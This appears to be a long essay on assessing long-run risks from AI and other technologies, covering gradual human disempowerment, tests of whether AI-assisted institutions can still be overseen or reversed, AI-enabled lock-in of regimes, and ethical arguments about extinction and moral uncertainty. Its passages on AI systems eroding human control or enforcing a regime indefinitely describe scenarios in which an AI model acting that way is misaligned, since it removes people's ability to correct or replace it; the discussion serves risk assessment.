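The evidence for delegation is fairly strong, at least in software. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Developers review the code afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

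Both companies sell AI coding tools and counted the code themselves, possibly in different ways. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of 90%. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from the United States. Even if the companies' figures are exact, they may not be typical of other employers.

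Figures on how much work AI does show very little about how much influence it has. A minister who dictates letters to a secretary delegates the typing but keeps control of the policy. Anthropic says that its engineers now direct and review Claude's work, and that people are still better at choosing which problems matter. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

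### Testing whether human influence is falling

If Claude writes code faster than people can check it, human review could become a formality. Anthropic already has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. A company could test whether its human reviewers still exercise control by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Their rejection rate is less useful, because a low rate could mean that the code is good or that nobody is reading it.

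A similar test would work for a benefits office. Inspectors could slip in some claims that the AI had decided wrongly and see whether officials overturned them. They could also compare the decisions of officials working with AI to those of officials working alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, says that important work could drift away from what people want if teams of people and AI won out because they were more efficient, even though their work expressed different values from the work of people alone.

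For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. Some of these measure how much people delegate to AI more than how much influence people still have. A better measure of the public's political influence would be how often government policy changes when public opinion does.

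Assessors need to start before an army or a benefits office adopts AI, because without a record from that time nobody could say how much control its people had lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline in human control could be too subtle to notice until people have already ceded authority, and that researchers lack a formal definition of this decline even for military systems.

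### Testing whether the effects reinforce one another

Suppose that for every point of economic influence people lose, they also lose *a* points of political influence, and that for every point of political influence they lose, they lose another *b* points of economic influence. As long as *ab* is between −1 and 1, an initial loss of one point eventually becomes:

total economic loss = 1/(1 − *ab*)

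If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is about 1.3 points. If both are 0.9, it is about 5.3. But people who lose their jobs may organise and gain political influence, which would make *a* negative. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.5, the total falls to 0.8, because people use that influence to win back some of what they lost.

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, and influence has no agreed unit, but assessors can still look for evidence of whether each effect is positive or negative. They could check whether AI companies spend more on lobbying as their revenue grows, and whether governments then loosen the rules on automation. They could also check whether regions that lose many jobs to AI later elect governments that protect workers. If protection usually followed, the loop would be weakening itself. A correlation would not be enough to establish these effects, since a recession could reduce both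 employment and turnout without either affecting the other.

### Testing whether people can still reverse the change

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate a lot may still keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The table shows how an assessor could check for these safeguards at the benefits office.

| Question | Test | Sign that reversal is easy | Sign that reversal is hard |
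| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the service run without the system? | Staff decide claims by hand for a week | Payments arrive late | Payments stop |
| Can officials replace the system? | Another supplier takes over one district | The switch takes months | Nobody else can get the data or understand the rules |
| Can voters change the policy? | Researchers follow a new law through to individual decisions | Decisions change as the law requires | The law passes and decisions stay the same |

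Repeating the tests each year would show the trend. If staff needed two days to restore payments in 2026 and two months in 2030, the office would be losing its ability to restore them, even though it passed both times. A failed test would not prove that the loss was permanent, because a government could still hire and train new staff. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to explain why the government could not do this, or why nobody with the power to do it would try.

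Competition could make a gradual change hard to reverse. If a country went back to slower human officials or soldiers while its rivals kept automated ones, it might become poorer or easier to attack. Reversal could then be unrealistic unless many countries acted together, even if it were technically easy.

Estimates of when a change becomes irreversible deserve little confidence so far. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models the years remaining, assuming that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, a figure taken from research on how organisations lose knowledge. At a steady 8%, an institution would lose half its capacity in a little over eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3%, at which the same loss would take about 23 years, to 15%, at which it would take a little over four. Until someone measures the rate in offices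 that use AI, any date for irreversibility will depend mostly on the rate the modeller chose.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values can no longer realistically be changed. Economists use the word for a milder condition, in which a choice is expensive to reverse because people have invested in it and built routines around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Britain settled a dispute over them with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard.

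Lock-in of this kind can end quickly once people coordinate. In 1886, railways in the American South converted thousands of miles of track to a nearly standard gauge in about two days. For lock-in to last for centuries, something would have to defeat every group that wanted to change it.

A gradual change is harder to reverse when durable institutions protect it, such as a constitution that nobody can amend without the consent of those who benefit from it. Concentrated power also makes reversal harder, because fewer people could change course and opponents of those in power have no rival to turn to. Human rulers die, and their successors may disagree with them, but an AI system could keep enforcing a founder's instructions, and copies could replace it if it failed.

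There are early, mild signs that AI systems can preserve rules over time. Jedlička suggests that choices about training data and instructions may leave "foundational imprints" on later models, and cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests in line with Chinese regulations. Developers can still retrain these models if they want to remove the imprints.

A regime is likely to last for a very long time only if its yearly risk of ending is very low. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a dictatorship could end through a succession crisis, a mutiny, a popular revolt or a foreign invasion, and that each has a 0.5% chance of ending it in any year. The regime has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. If AI removed every threat except invasion, that chance would rise to 61%, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only 0.7%. For the regime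 to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, its total risk of ending would have to be about 1 in 10,000 a year.

An assessor who claims that AI could lock in a regime permanently should consider every way the regime might end. For example, automated soldiers could make mutiny much less likely without doing anything to prevent a foreign invasion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but it might split. Whether a particular locked-in future would be bad is a separate ethical question.

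### Would societies adapt?

Jedlička mainly objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People organise when a technology threatens them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In recent years American screenwriters have demanded rules on the use of AI, and some activists have gone on hunger strike to stop the development of more advanced systems.

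He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both its use and what people say about it. This challenges Kulveit and colleagues' description of the disempowerment as "global and permanent", because a large country that kept people in charge could show others that it was possible and might help them do the same.

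Kulveit and colleagues partly explain why gradual changes may become irreversible. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. AI could remove both sources of leverage by replacing workers and soldiers. The countries that gave up the most human control might also become the richest and most powerful, which would put pressure on the rest to follow.

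The historical examples fit this answer fairly well. The machine-breakers show that people resist, but they did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had only short-lived direct effects. He also accepts that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that past recoveries may mislead us because we are among the survivors. His argument is therefore stronger against a smooth, unopposed decline than against people ending up without power. It also suggests that resistance is most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

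### Are the scenarios falsifiable, and are they new?

Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment could come with economic growth, low crime and good public services. A critic could fairly ask what would count against the theory if both prosperity and poverty are compatible with it. Kasirzadeh faces the similar objection that nobody could track so many small disruptions and predict their combined effect. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and to simulate how the risks interact, but she leaves the critical thresholds for later work. There is no measure of accumulated social damage comparable to climate scientists' measurements of carbon dioxide in the air.

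Supporters of the theory could answer the objection by making predictions with dates. Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI systems did most office work and that share barely moved over the next ten years, the economic part of the argument would look much weaker. It would also count against the theory if services kept passing the reversibility tests as they adopted more AI. Assessors can only give a probability that the loss will last, as with any claim of permanence.

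Another objection is that these are ordinary social changes described in alarming terms, since people have long depended on experts, markets and machines that they don't understand. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work. The tests for reversal offer a reply that, unlike this one, doesn't depend on a forecast.

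A modern hospital cannot run for long without electricity, so it fails the test of whether it can run without the system. Yet few people would say that electricity has disempowered humanity, because hospitals can buy generators, governments can replace a power company, and voters can change energy policy. The same reasoning would apply to a society that depended on AI in this way, but not to one in which officials could not replace the AI and new laws made no difference to what it did.

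The complaint applies more strongly to Kasirzadeh's scenario, because most of the problems in it already exist, such as disinformation, surveillance and unfair profiling. She says that not all social risks have existential implications, and argues that researchers of present harms and of existential risk should work together more. That is sensible, but a government already has good reason to stop an AI system from profiling people unfairly. Saying that the system also contributes to existential risk adds the claim that its effects would combine with others and become permanent.

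## Assessing ethical claims about the long-run future

Even a perfect forecast of a technology's effects would not settle whether they were bad or whether anyone had the right to risk them. The answers depend partly on moral beliefs, which experiments cannot confirm. An assessor can still check whether an ethical argument is valid, which of its premises depend on facts, and who could reasonably reject the others.

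### Three kinds of ethical claim

Suppose a government plans to link every camera, phone and bank account in the country to an automated surveillance system. Critics could object to the outcome, to the risk the government is taking with other people's lives, or to what the system would do to people's values.

| Claim | Factual premises | Moral premises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome would be bad, because the system would lead to permanent tyranny | Rulers would use the system to defeat every attempt to remove them | Having no say over one's rulers is a grave loss, even for people who live comfortably |
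| The government would wrong its citizens by imposing the risk | The system makes tyranny more likely, and citizens have not agreed to it and cannot avoid it | Nobody may expose others to a grave danger without their consent or a strong enough justification |
| The system would lead people to mistaken values, because children who grew up with it would stop caring about privacy | Living under surveillance makes people care less about privacy | Privacy is worth having even for people who do not want it |

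Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A citizen who dreads tyranny might think a small risk of it fair if voters had approved the system as a defence against terrorism. The government could wrong its citizens even if tyranny never followed, much as a drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he gets home safely. And children could stop valuing privacy in a country that remained a democracy.

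### What an ethical argument needs

An assessor can ask four things of an ethical argument:

1. The conclusion follows from the premises.
2. Evidence supports the factual premises.
3. The moral premises are explicit.
4. The conclusion survives on other reasonable moral views, or the assessor says which views reject it.

The argument "The system will end privacy, so the government must not build it" fails the first requirement. It becomes valid if the critic adds the premise that governments must never end privacy, but that premise is so strong that few people would accept it once they saw it written down.

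To apply the fourth requirement, the assessor replaces the moral premises with those of other views. A cruel tyranny is bad on nearly every view, because its subjects suffer and it violates their rights. A comfortable tyranny is harder to condemn, because people who care only about well-being might not object to it. A critic therefore has to argue that self-government matters for its own sake.

There is no agreed test of which moral views are reasonable. A workable minimum standard is that a view is consistent and that informed people still hold it after considering the main objections. A conclusion that only one such view supports could still be true, but a government that acts on it imposes that view on people who have good grounds to disagree.

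### Why extinction would be bad

Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. This comparison is a good test of moral theories because theories that condemn both wars can disagree about how much worse the last 80 million deaths make the second one.

On the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives. If a war killed everyone, the deaths of the last 1% of people would then matter far more than the deaths of the other 99%, because they would also prevent every later life. This conclusion depends on the factual premises that humanity would recover from a war that killed only 99% of people, and that later lives would be good on balance, even counting humanity's effects on animals.

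The total view also has an implication that many people find unacceptable. Suppose one world has ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each, for a total of one trillion. A second world has two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living. The second world's total is two trillion, so the total view ranks it higher. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided it without other absurd results, and admitted in 1984 that he had not found one.

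Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In the simplest version, people who never exist lose nothing, so the 100% war is only about 1% worse than the 99% war. It is still one of the worst events imaginable, because it kills everyone alive. Greaves says it is less clear what person-affecting views in general imply about extinction. The last generation might also be worse off in ways that a death toll does not measure, since activities such as planting forests or training students would lose much of their point.

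Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction would be bad. Someone who holds such a view can condemn the agony of a nuclear war that causes extinction and still count the absence of later suffering in its favour.

On other views, things besides well-being also have value. Parfit noted that people who care little about the sum of happiness could still agree with him about the two wars if they valued the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. The greatest achievements of these kinds might lie in future centuries, and extinction would prevent them. Parfit expressly said that his conclusion did not require a theory that adds up well-being, though Moreta Reyes (2025) attributes it to one in *La última frontera de la filosofía*.

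A violent extinction would therefore be terrible on almost any view. But only some views imply that it would be far worse than a war that killed 99% of people, so an assessor who relies on that claim has to defend one of them, such as the total view or a view about achievement.

### How the public judges extinction

Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. The researchers took participants who chose the difference between 80%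 and 100% to be judging extinction "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question:

- The control version simply listed the three outcomes.
- In the animals version, the victims were zebras.
- In the sterilization version, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them.
- The salience version asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction.
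- In the utopia version, humanity would go on to a very long future that was better than today in every way, unless it went extinct.

The students saw only the control and utopia versions. Another 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups, also saw only these two versions. All 71 named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

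| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

In the British and American samples, every increase over the control version was statistically significant except the American result for sterilization. Schubert and his co-authors conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future unless reminded of it. They doubt that the control answers reflect considered views, partly because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

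Two details make the figures harder to interpret. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Judged by deaths alone, the first difference is four times the second, whereas in Parfit's version it is 99 times, so the same people might have answered his question differently. The utopia version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been responding to that loss and not to the happiness of future people.

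In an earlier sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad. But when Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint. The total view implies a clear yes, at least if nobody else is made worse off, so the public's dislike of extinction is weak evidence that people hold that view.

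More recent surveys found similar opinions. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample said extinction within about a century would be bad, while between 7% and 9% said it would be good. The reasons that Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. These reasons come from different moral theories, but many people seem to hold all of them.

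How much priority people give to preventing extinction also depends on how they are asked. In one of the American samples, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When the other American sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

Such intuitions help an assessor see which premises the public is likely to dispute, and they may point to values that a simple theory leaves out. But they can't settle how bad extinction would be, because a short reminder about the future doubled the share of people who found it uniquely bad. The existential-risk supporters' answers don't settle it either, since people who already found extinction uniquely bad were more likely to join that cause. Even a stable majority can be badly wrong, as most people were in the many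 past societies that accepted slavery.

### Jonas's duty to future humanity

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a duty to keep humanity going that does not depend on adding up well-being. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argues that earlier ethics assumed that human nature was fixed and that actions mainly affected people nearby and in the near future. "Love thy neighbor" suited a world in which ploughing and fishing seemed unable to do nature any lasting harm. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, accumulate and cannot be undone, so past experience is a poor guide to the conditions in which each generation acts.

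Jonas concluded that people have a duty to learn as much about the effects of their actions as the scale of those actions demands. He thought they would never fully manage it, because their ability to make things exceeds their ability to predict the effects. He therefore held that they also have a duty to recognise their ignorance and restrain themselves accordingly.

Hans Jonas's best-known principle is that the effects of people's actions should be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", as worded in transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023). Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes a stricter version, which forbids ever gambling with "the existence or essence of man as a whole".

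The principle covers both survival and the kind of life people lead. It does not require as many people as possible, so a stable population of one billion could satisfy it. A much larger population kept happy and obedient by drugs might violate it, even if total well-being were higher.

The principle's moral implications depend mostly on what "genuine" means. A transhumanist might count a 1,000-year life in an enhanced body as genuinely human, while a religious conservative might not. An assessor who uses the principle has to say which features of human life must continue, such as freedom or the ability to take responsibility, and why.

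Jonas also proposed a "heuristics of fear", which gives the worse forecast priority over the better one. If one group of experts predicts that a technology will bring prosperity and another predicts that it will destroy humanity, people should act on the second prediction, mainly because they can usually recover from missing a benefit but not from extinction. Jonas correctly added that people issue warnings to prevent disasters, so a disaster that never happens does not prove the warning wrong. But this also makes warnings hard to test, because a successful warning can look exactly like a groundless one afterwards.

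The rule gives no guidance when a precaution could itself lead to a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Taken literally, it would also have stopped research on polywater. It works best when there is a plausible mechanism by which a technology could threaten all of humanity, and people can live without the improvement the technology offers. Mirror bacteria fit that description fairly well.

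### Imposing a risk on other people

Claims about consent, unequal exposure to risk and justice between generations concern how people treat one another, so estimating how bad the outcome would be is not enough to test them.

A practical principle is that imposing a risk can be fair if the people exposed to it share the benefits and have a say in the decision. Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would be less practical, because any one person could veto roads, factories and vaccines. An assessor can check much of whether a risk meets the two conditions. For example, a company whose technology could kill everyone puts eight billion people at risk, and most of them cannot vote for the government that regulates it. Whether that makes the risk unjust is a moral question, but the company's defenders cannot settle it by citing an election in one country.

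Unequal exposure can matter even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Suppose one power station gives each of 1,000 villagers a 1% chance of death, and another gives each of ten million city residents a one-in-a-million chance. Each station has ten expected deaths. If all the electricity from the first station goes to the city, the villagers have a complaint about it that no city resident has about the second.

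Future people often bear risks from which earlier generations benefited, and they cannot consent to them. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later it leaks, killing and injuring thousands. Parfit assumes that the same people would have lived whether or not the technician checked the tank. The victims are therefore worse off because of him, and it is hard to see why it should matter that they did not exist when he neglected his job.

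The non-identity problem arises because large policies affect who comes into existence. Suppose that a country chooses cheap energy that will cause a catastrophe in 200 years over a safer, more expensive kind. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries the population consists of different people than it would have under the safer policy. If the victims had lives worth living before the catastrophe, they cannot say that the safer policy would have been better for them, because they would never have existed under it.

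In a later talk, Parfit defended what he called the No-Difference View, on which such a choice is just as wrong even though it is worse for no one, but he accepted that not everyone agreed. Some philosophers reply that the victims still have a complaint because the policy violated their rights, even if their lives were worth living. In 1984 Parfit had suggested concealing the problem from people deciding on nuclear energy, since they would be more likely to choose correctly if they wrongly believed that the risky policy harmed its victims. An assessor who states moral premises openly cannot follow that advice, and should explain whether the argument relies on the No-Difference View, on rights, or on something else.

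People alive now can object to others gambling with their lives, even though extinction would leave no later generation to complain. This objection does not depend on how many people would live in the future or whether their lives would count, so it is one of the more robust ethical arguments against imposing a risk of extinction. However, it applies almost as strongly to a risk of killing 99% of people.

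### How technology changes moral norms

Philosophers of technology use the term "technomoral change" for the ways technology and morality influence each other. With mechanical ventilators, doctors could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death, and the law in many countries now does so. Ultrasound scans and prenatal tests give parents information about a fetus that earlier parents did not have, so they face new decisions.

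These examples show that technology can change norms without making them worse. An assessor who claims that a technology has led people to mistaken values needs evidence that the technology caused the change and an argument that the new values are mistaken.

It is difficult to establish whether a technology caused a change in values. Attitudes to sex before marriage became more liberal after the contraceptive pill arrived, but women's education and employment were also rising and religious observance was falling in many of the same countries. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing otherwise similar places that adopted a technology at different times.

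Jonas thought that technology had changed people's idea of what human life is for. In his view, success in making things is rewarded, and managing what people have made requires more invention, so the ability to invent gains prestige and money at the expense of other human abilities. Theis (2019) lists further pressures in Jonas's account, including competition, population growth, the hope of an ever better life, and the pursuit of power. Historians and economists could test parts of this, for instance by measuring how universities divide their money between engineering and the humanities. But someone who thinks invention is the best use of human talent could accept all the evidence and still consider the change progress.

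One useful test is whether people would keep their new values if they knew how they had acquired them. If citizens stopped worrying about surveillance because the government had hidden its abuses, learning about those abuses might change their minds. If they knew all the relevant facts and still did not care, the claim that they were mistaken would rest only on the moral premise that privacy matters whether or not people care about it.

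### Wrongs that a society does not notice

Preserving today's values could be as serious a mistake as adopting worse ones. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably committing grave wrongs without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society are responsible, such as slavery.

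Williams's inductive argument is that nearly every past society did something terrible that many of its members considered acceptable. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would therefore be surprising if the present generation were the first to get everything right. Williams adds that the first generation to do so will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and today's adults did not have such parents.

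His disjunctive argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. A society could be mistaken about animals, prisons, abortion, foreign poverty or its duties to future people, and often in either direction. Suppose that someone is 95% confident that each of 15 practices is not a moral catastrophe. If the questions are independent, the chance that none of them is a catastrophe is:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 54%, assuming the 15 judgements are independent. If they were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be only 5%, and if no two of them could both be wrong, it would be 75%. Williams thinks 54% is too low, because his list is incomplete and some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. But some mistakes probably share a cause, such as a wrong view of which beings matter morally, which would lower the figure.

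Both arguments assume that there are moral facts that a society can be wrong about, and Williams says so. Someone who denies this could still worry that people will later regret what they do now, but would have less reason to call those actions mistakes.

Williams argues that a society can only go so far in protecting itself from wrongdoing by avoiding anything that might be wrong, because often every option might be wrong. For example, a country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or it may be fighting too few and failing to rescue people from tyrants. Precautions against one wrong also use up money that could prevent another, and nobody can take precautions against a wrong that nobody has thought of.

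He recommends making mistakes easier to discover and correct by supporting research, including research in ethics, helping good ideas spread, saving money for the cost of reform, and avoiding laws that are hard to repeal. In 1861 the United States Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have made slavery, one of the country's worst wrongs, harder to correct by barring the federal government from abolishing it and blocking later amendments on the subject. The states did not ratify it.

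The argument gives people a reason to oppose technological lock-in even if they approve of the values it would preserve. A regime that used AI to enforce today's morality forever would also enforce its undiscovered mistakes. However, flexible rules also make it easier to abandon good protections, such as those for minorities. Williams accepts that flexibility has to compete with other aims, and that some sacrifices for the sake of progress, such as giving up privacy so that researchers can collect more data, might themselves turn out to be wrong.

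### Choosing under moral uncertainty

An assessor who is unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory a credence, or degree of belief, and compare the options under each. The result can depend heavily on how the assessor converts the theories' values to a common scale.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The extinction programme reduces the probability of extinction by one in a million. The disease programme will certainly save 10,000 people. The assessor has 80% credence in a simple person-affecting theory, which counts only people now alive, and 20% credence in the total view. For simplicity, suppose also that 100 billion more people would live if humanity survived, that all lives are equally good, and that the disease programme has no effect on later generations.

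On the person-affecting theory, the extinction-prevention programme saves 8,000 expected lives (eight billion ÷ one million). On the total view, it also saves 100,000 expected future lives.

| Programme | Person-affecting theory (80%) | Total view (20%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | 8,000 | 108,000 |
| Disease | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both theories agree that saving a living person is good, so the assessor could use one such life as the unit for both. The expected values are then:

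extinction programme: 0.8 × 8,000 + 0.2 × 108,000 = 28,000

disease programme: 0.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 10,000

The extinction programme comes out well ahead, and would still come out ahead with any credence in the total view above 2%, because so much more is at stake on that view. Someone who thinks the total view is probably false could fairly object that it still determines the decision.

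The assessor could instead give each theory an equal range, scoring its best option 1 and its worst option 0. The extinction programme then scores 0 on the person-affecting theory and 1 on the total view, for an expected score of 0.2. The disease programme has an expected score of 0.8 and ranks higher, although the facts and the credences are the same as before.

When theories are given equal ranges, adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse a decision. Suppose that the government adds the option of doing nothing, which saves nobody and ranks last on both theories. The extinction programme now scores 0.8 on the person-affecting theory and 1 on the total view, for an expected score of 0.84. The disease programme, which had the higher expected score before, now scores 1 and about 0.09, for an expected score of about 0.82.

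Some moral views do not fit on a numerical scale. Jonas's rule against gambling with humanity's existence, for example, is a prohibition that doesn't specify how bad breaking it would be. If the assessor treats breaking it as infinitely bad, the rule will outweigh everything else, even if the assessor has only a tiny credence in it. Any finite value will be hard to justify.

Since there is no agreed way to choose the scale, the assessor can report how much the choice matters. Let *k* be the weight of one life on the total view's scale, compared with one life on the person-affecting scale. The extinction programme is better by 98,000 lives on the total view and worse by 2,000 on the person-affecting theory, so it wins if:

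0.2 × *k* × 98,000 > 0.8 × 2,000

So *k* must be greater than about 0.08. A minister who thinks the two theories value a life about equally should choose the extinction programme, and one who gives the total view less than a twelfth of that weight should choose the disease programme.

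## Ranking threats and interventions

In the previous example, the government already knew what its extinction and disease programmes would achieve, but governments and charities usually start with a list of threats and have to find out which ones they can do something about. The worst threat does not always deserve the most money. A star exploding close to the solar system could do more damage than any pandemic, but nobody can stop it, whereas a health ministry can buy vaccines.

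### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems using three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little other people already spend on it. In suitable units, the three multiply together:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in spending) × (% increase in spending ÷ extra dollar)

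Suppose that solving one problem would save a million lives and solving another would save 100,000. The world spends $10 billion on the larger problem and $10 million on the smaller one, and a 1% increase in spending would solve 0.1% of either. For the larger problem, that increase costs $100 million and saves 1,000 lives, or $100,000 per life. For the smaller one, it costs $100,000 and saves 100 lives, or $1,000 per life. Extra money would save more lives if spent on the smaller problem, because it is so neglected.

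Neglect is only a rough guide, since a problem may be neglected because competent people examined it and found nothing worth funding. An assessor who can directly estimate what another million dollars would achieve does not need the three criteria.

A threat's scale also depends on which outcome is being assessed. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. Someone who wants to prevent mass death could reasonably give the two threats similar priority, while someone who cares only about existential catastrophe would consider engineered pandemics 30 times as important.

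### Maxipok

Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom argues for it roughly as follows:

1. The Earth could remain habitable for another billion years and support a billion people at a time. If each lived for about a century, that would be 10¹⁶ lives.
2. An existential catastrophe would forfeit most of the value of those lives.
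3. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore be worth about 10⁸, or 100 million, lives.
4. Hardly any other project could do as much good, so people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually give this one priority.

The argument assumes that lives are usually good, that their value can be added together, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom presents these as simplifying assumptions, and many people reject them. The argument also assumes that humanity would probably last for about a billion years if it avoided catastrophe now.

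Bostrom does not consider maxipok an absolute principle, because there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He recommends it for setting priorities, because altruism is too scarce to waste. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. Extinction remains possible whatever people do, so the worst outcome of every option is much the same, and maximin would favour whichever option was most enjoyable before the end. Maximin would therefore imply that people should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", which Bostrom finds implausible.

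Under maxipok, a programme that prevents collapses could rank above one that prevents extinction, because a collapse without recovery is also an existential catastrophe.

### Two programmes with the same cost

Suppose a government can afford one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and programme B cuts the risk of a collapse that would kill four billion people by 0.1 percentage points. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the expected numbers of lives saved are:

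programme A: 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000

programme B: 0.001 × 4 billion = 4 million

B is five times as good. Now suppose that extinction would also forfeit *F* future lives, each worth as much as a present one, and that civilization always recovers from a collapse without any loss of future lives. A is then better if:

0.0001 × (8 billion + *F*) > 4 million

So *F* must be greater than 32 billion, four times the present population. If Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives is right, A is better by a huge margin, since it saves about a trillion expected lives.

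That margin depends on the assumption that every collapse ends in recovery. If a fraction *q* of collapses were permanent and forfeited the same *F* lives, B would save 0.001 × (4 billion + *qF*) expected lives, and A would win only if:

*F* > 32 billion ÷ (1 − 10*q*)

| Share of collapses that are permanent | Future lives needed for A to win |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | More than 32 billion |
| 5% | More than 64 billion |
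| 9% | More than 320 billion |
| 10% or more | A never wins |

If *q* is 10%, each programme prevents the same expected loss of future lives, and B saves 3.2 million more present people. If *q* is higher, B does better on both measures. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, present deaths hardly affect the comparison, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether *q* is above or below 10%. Better evidence on recovery could therefore change the decision more than a better estimate of the future population.

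The relevant *q* is the share of permanent collapses among those programme B would prevent. If the programme prevented mainly mild collapses, such as those from regional wars, that share could be close to zero even if half of all severe collapses were permanent.

### Thorstad's challenge

The number of future lives at stake also depends on the risks humanity would face in later centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high should often place less value on reducing it, because a species in constant danger probably has a short future.

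He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

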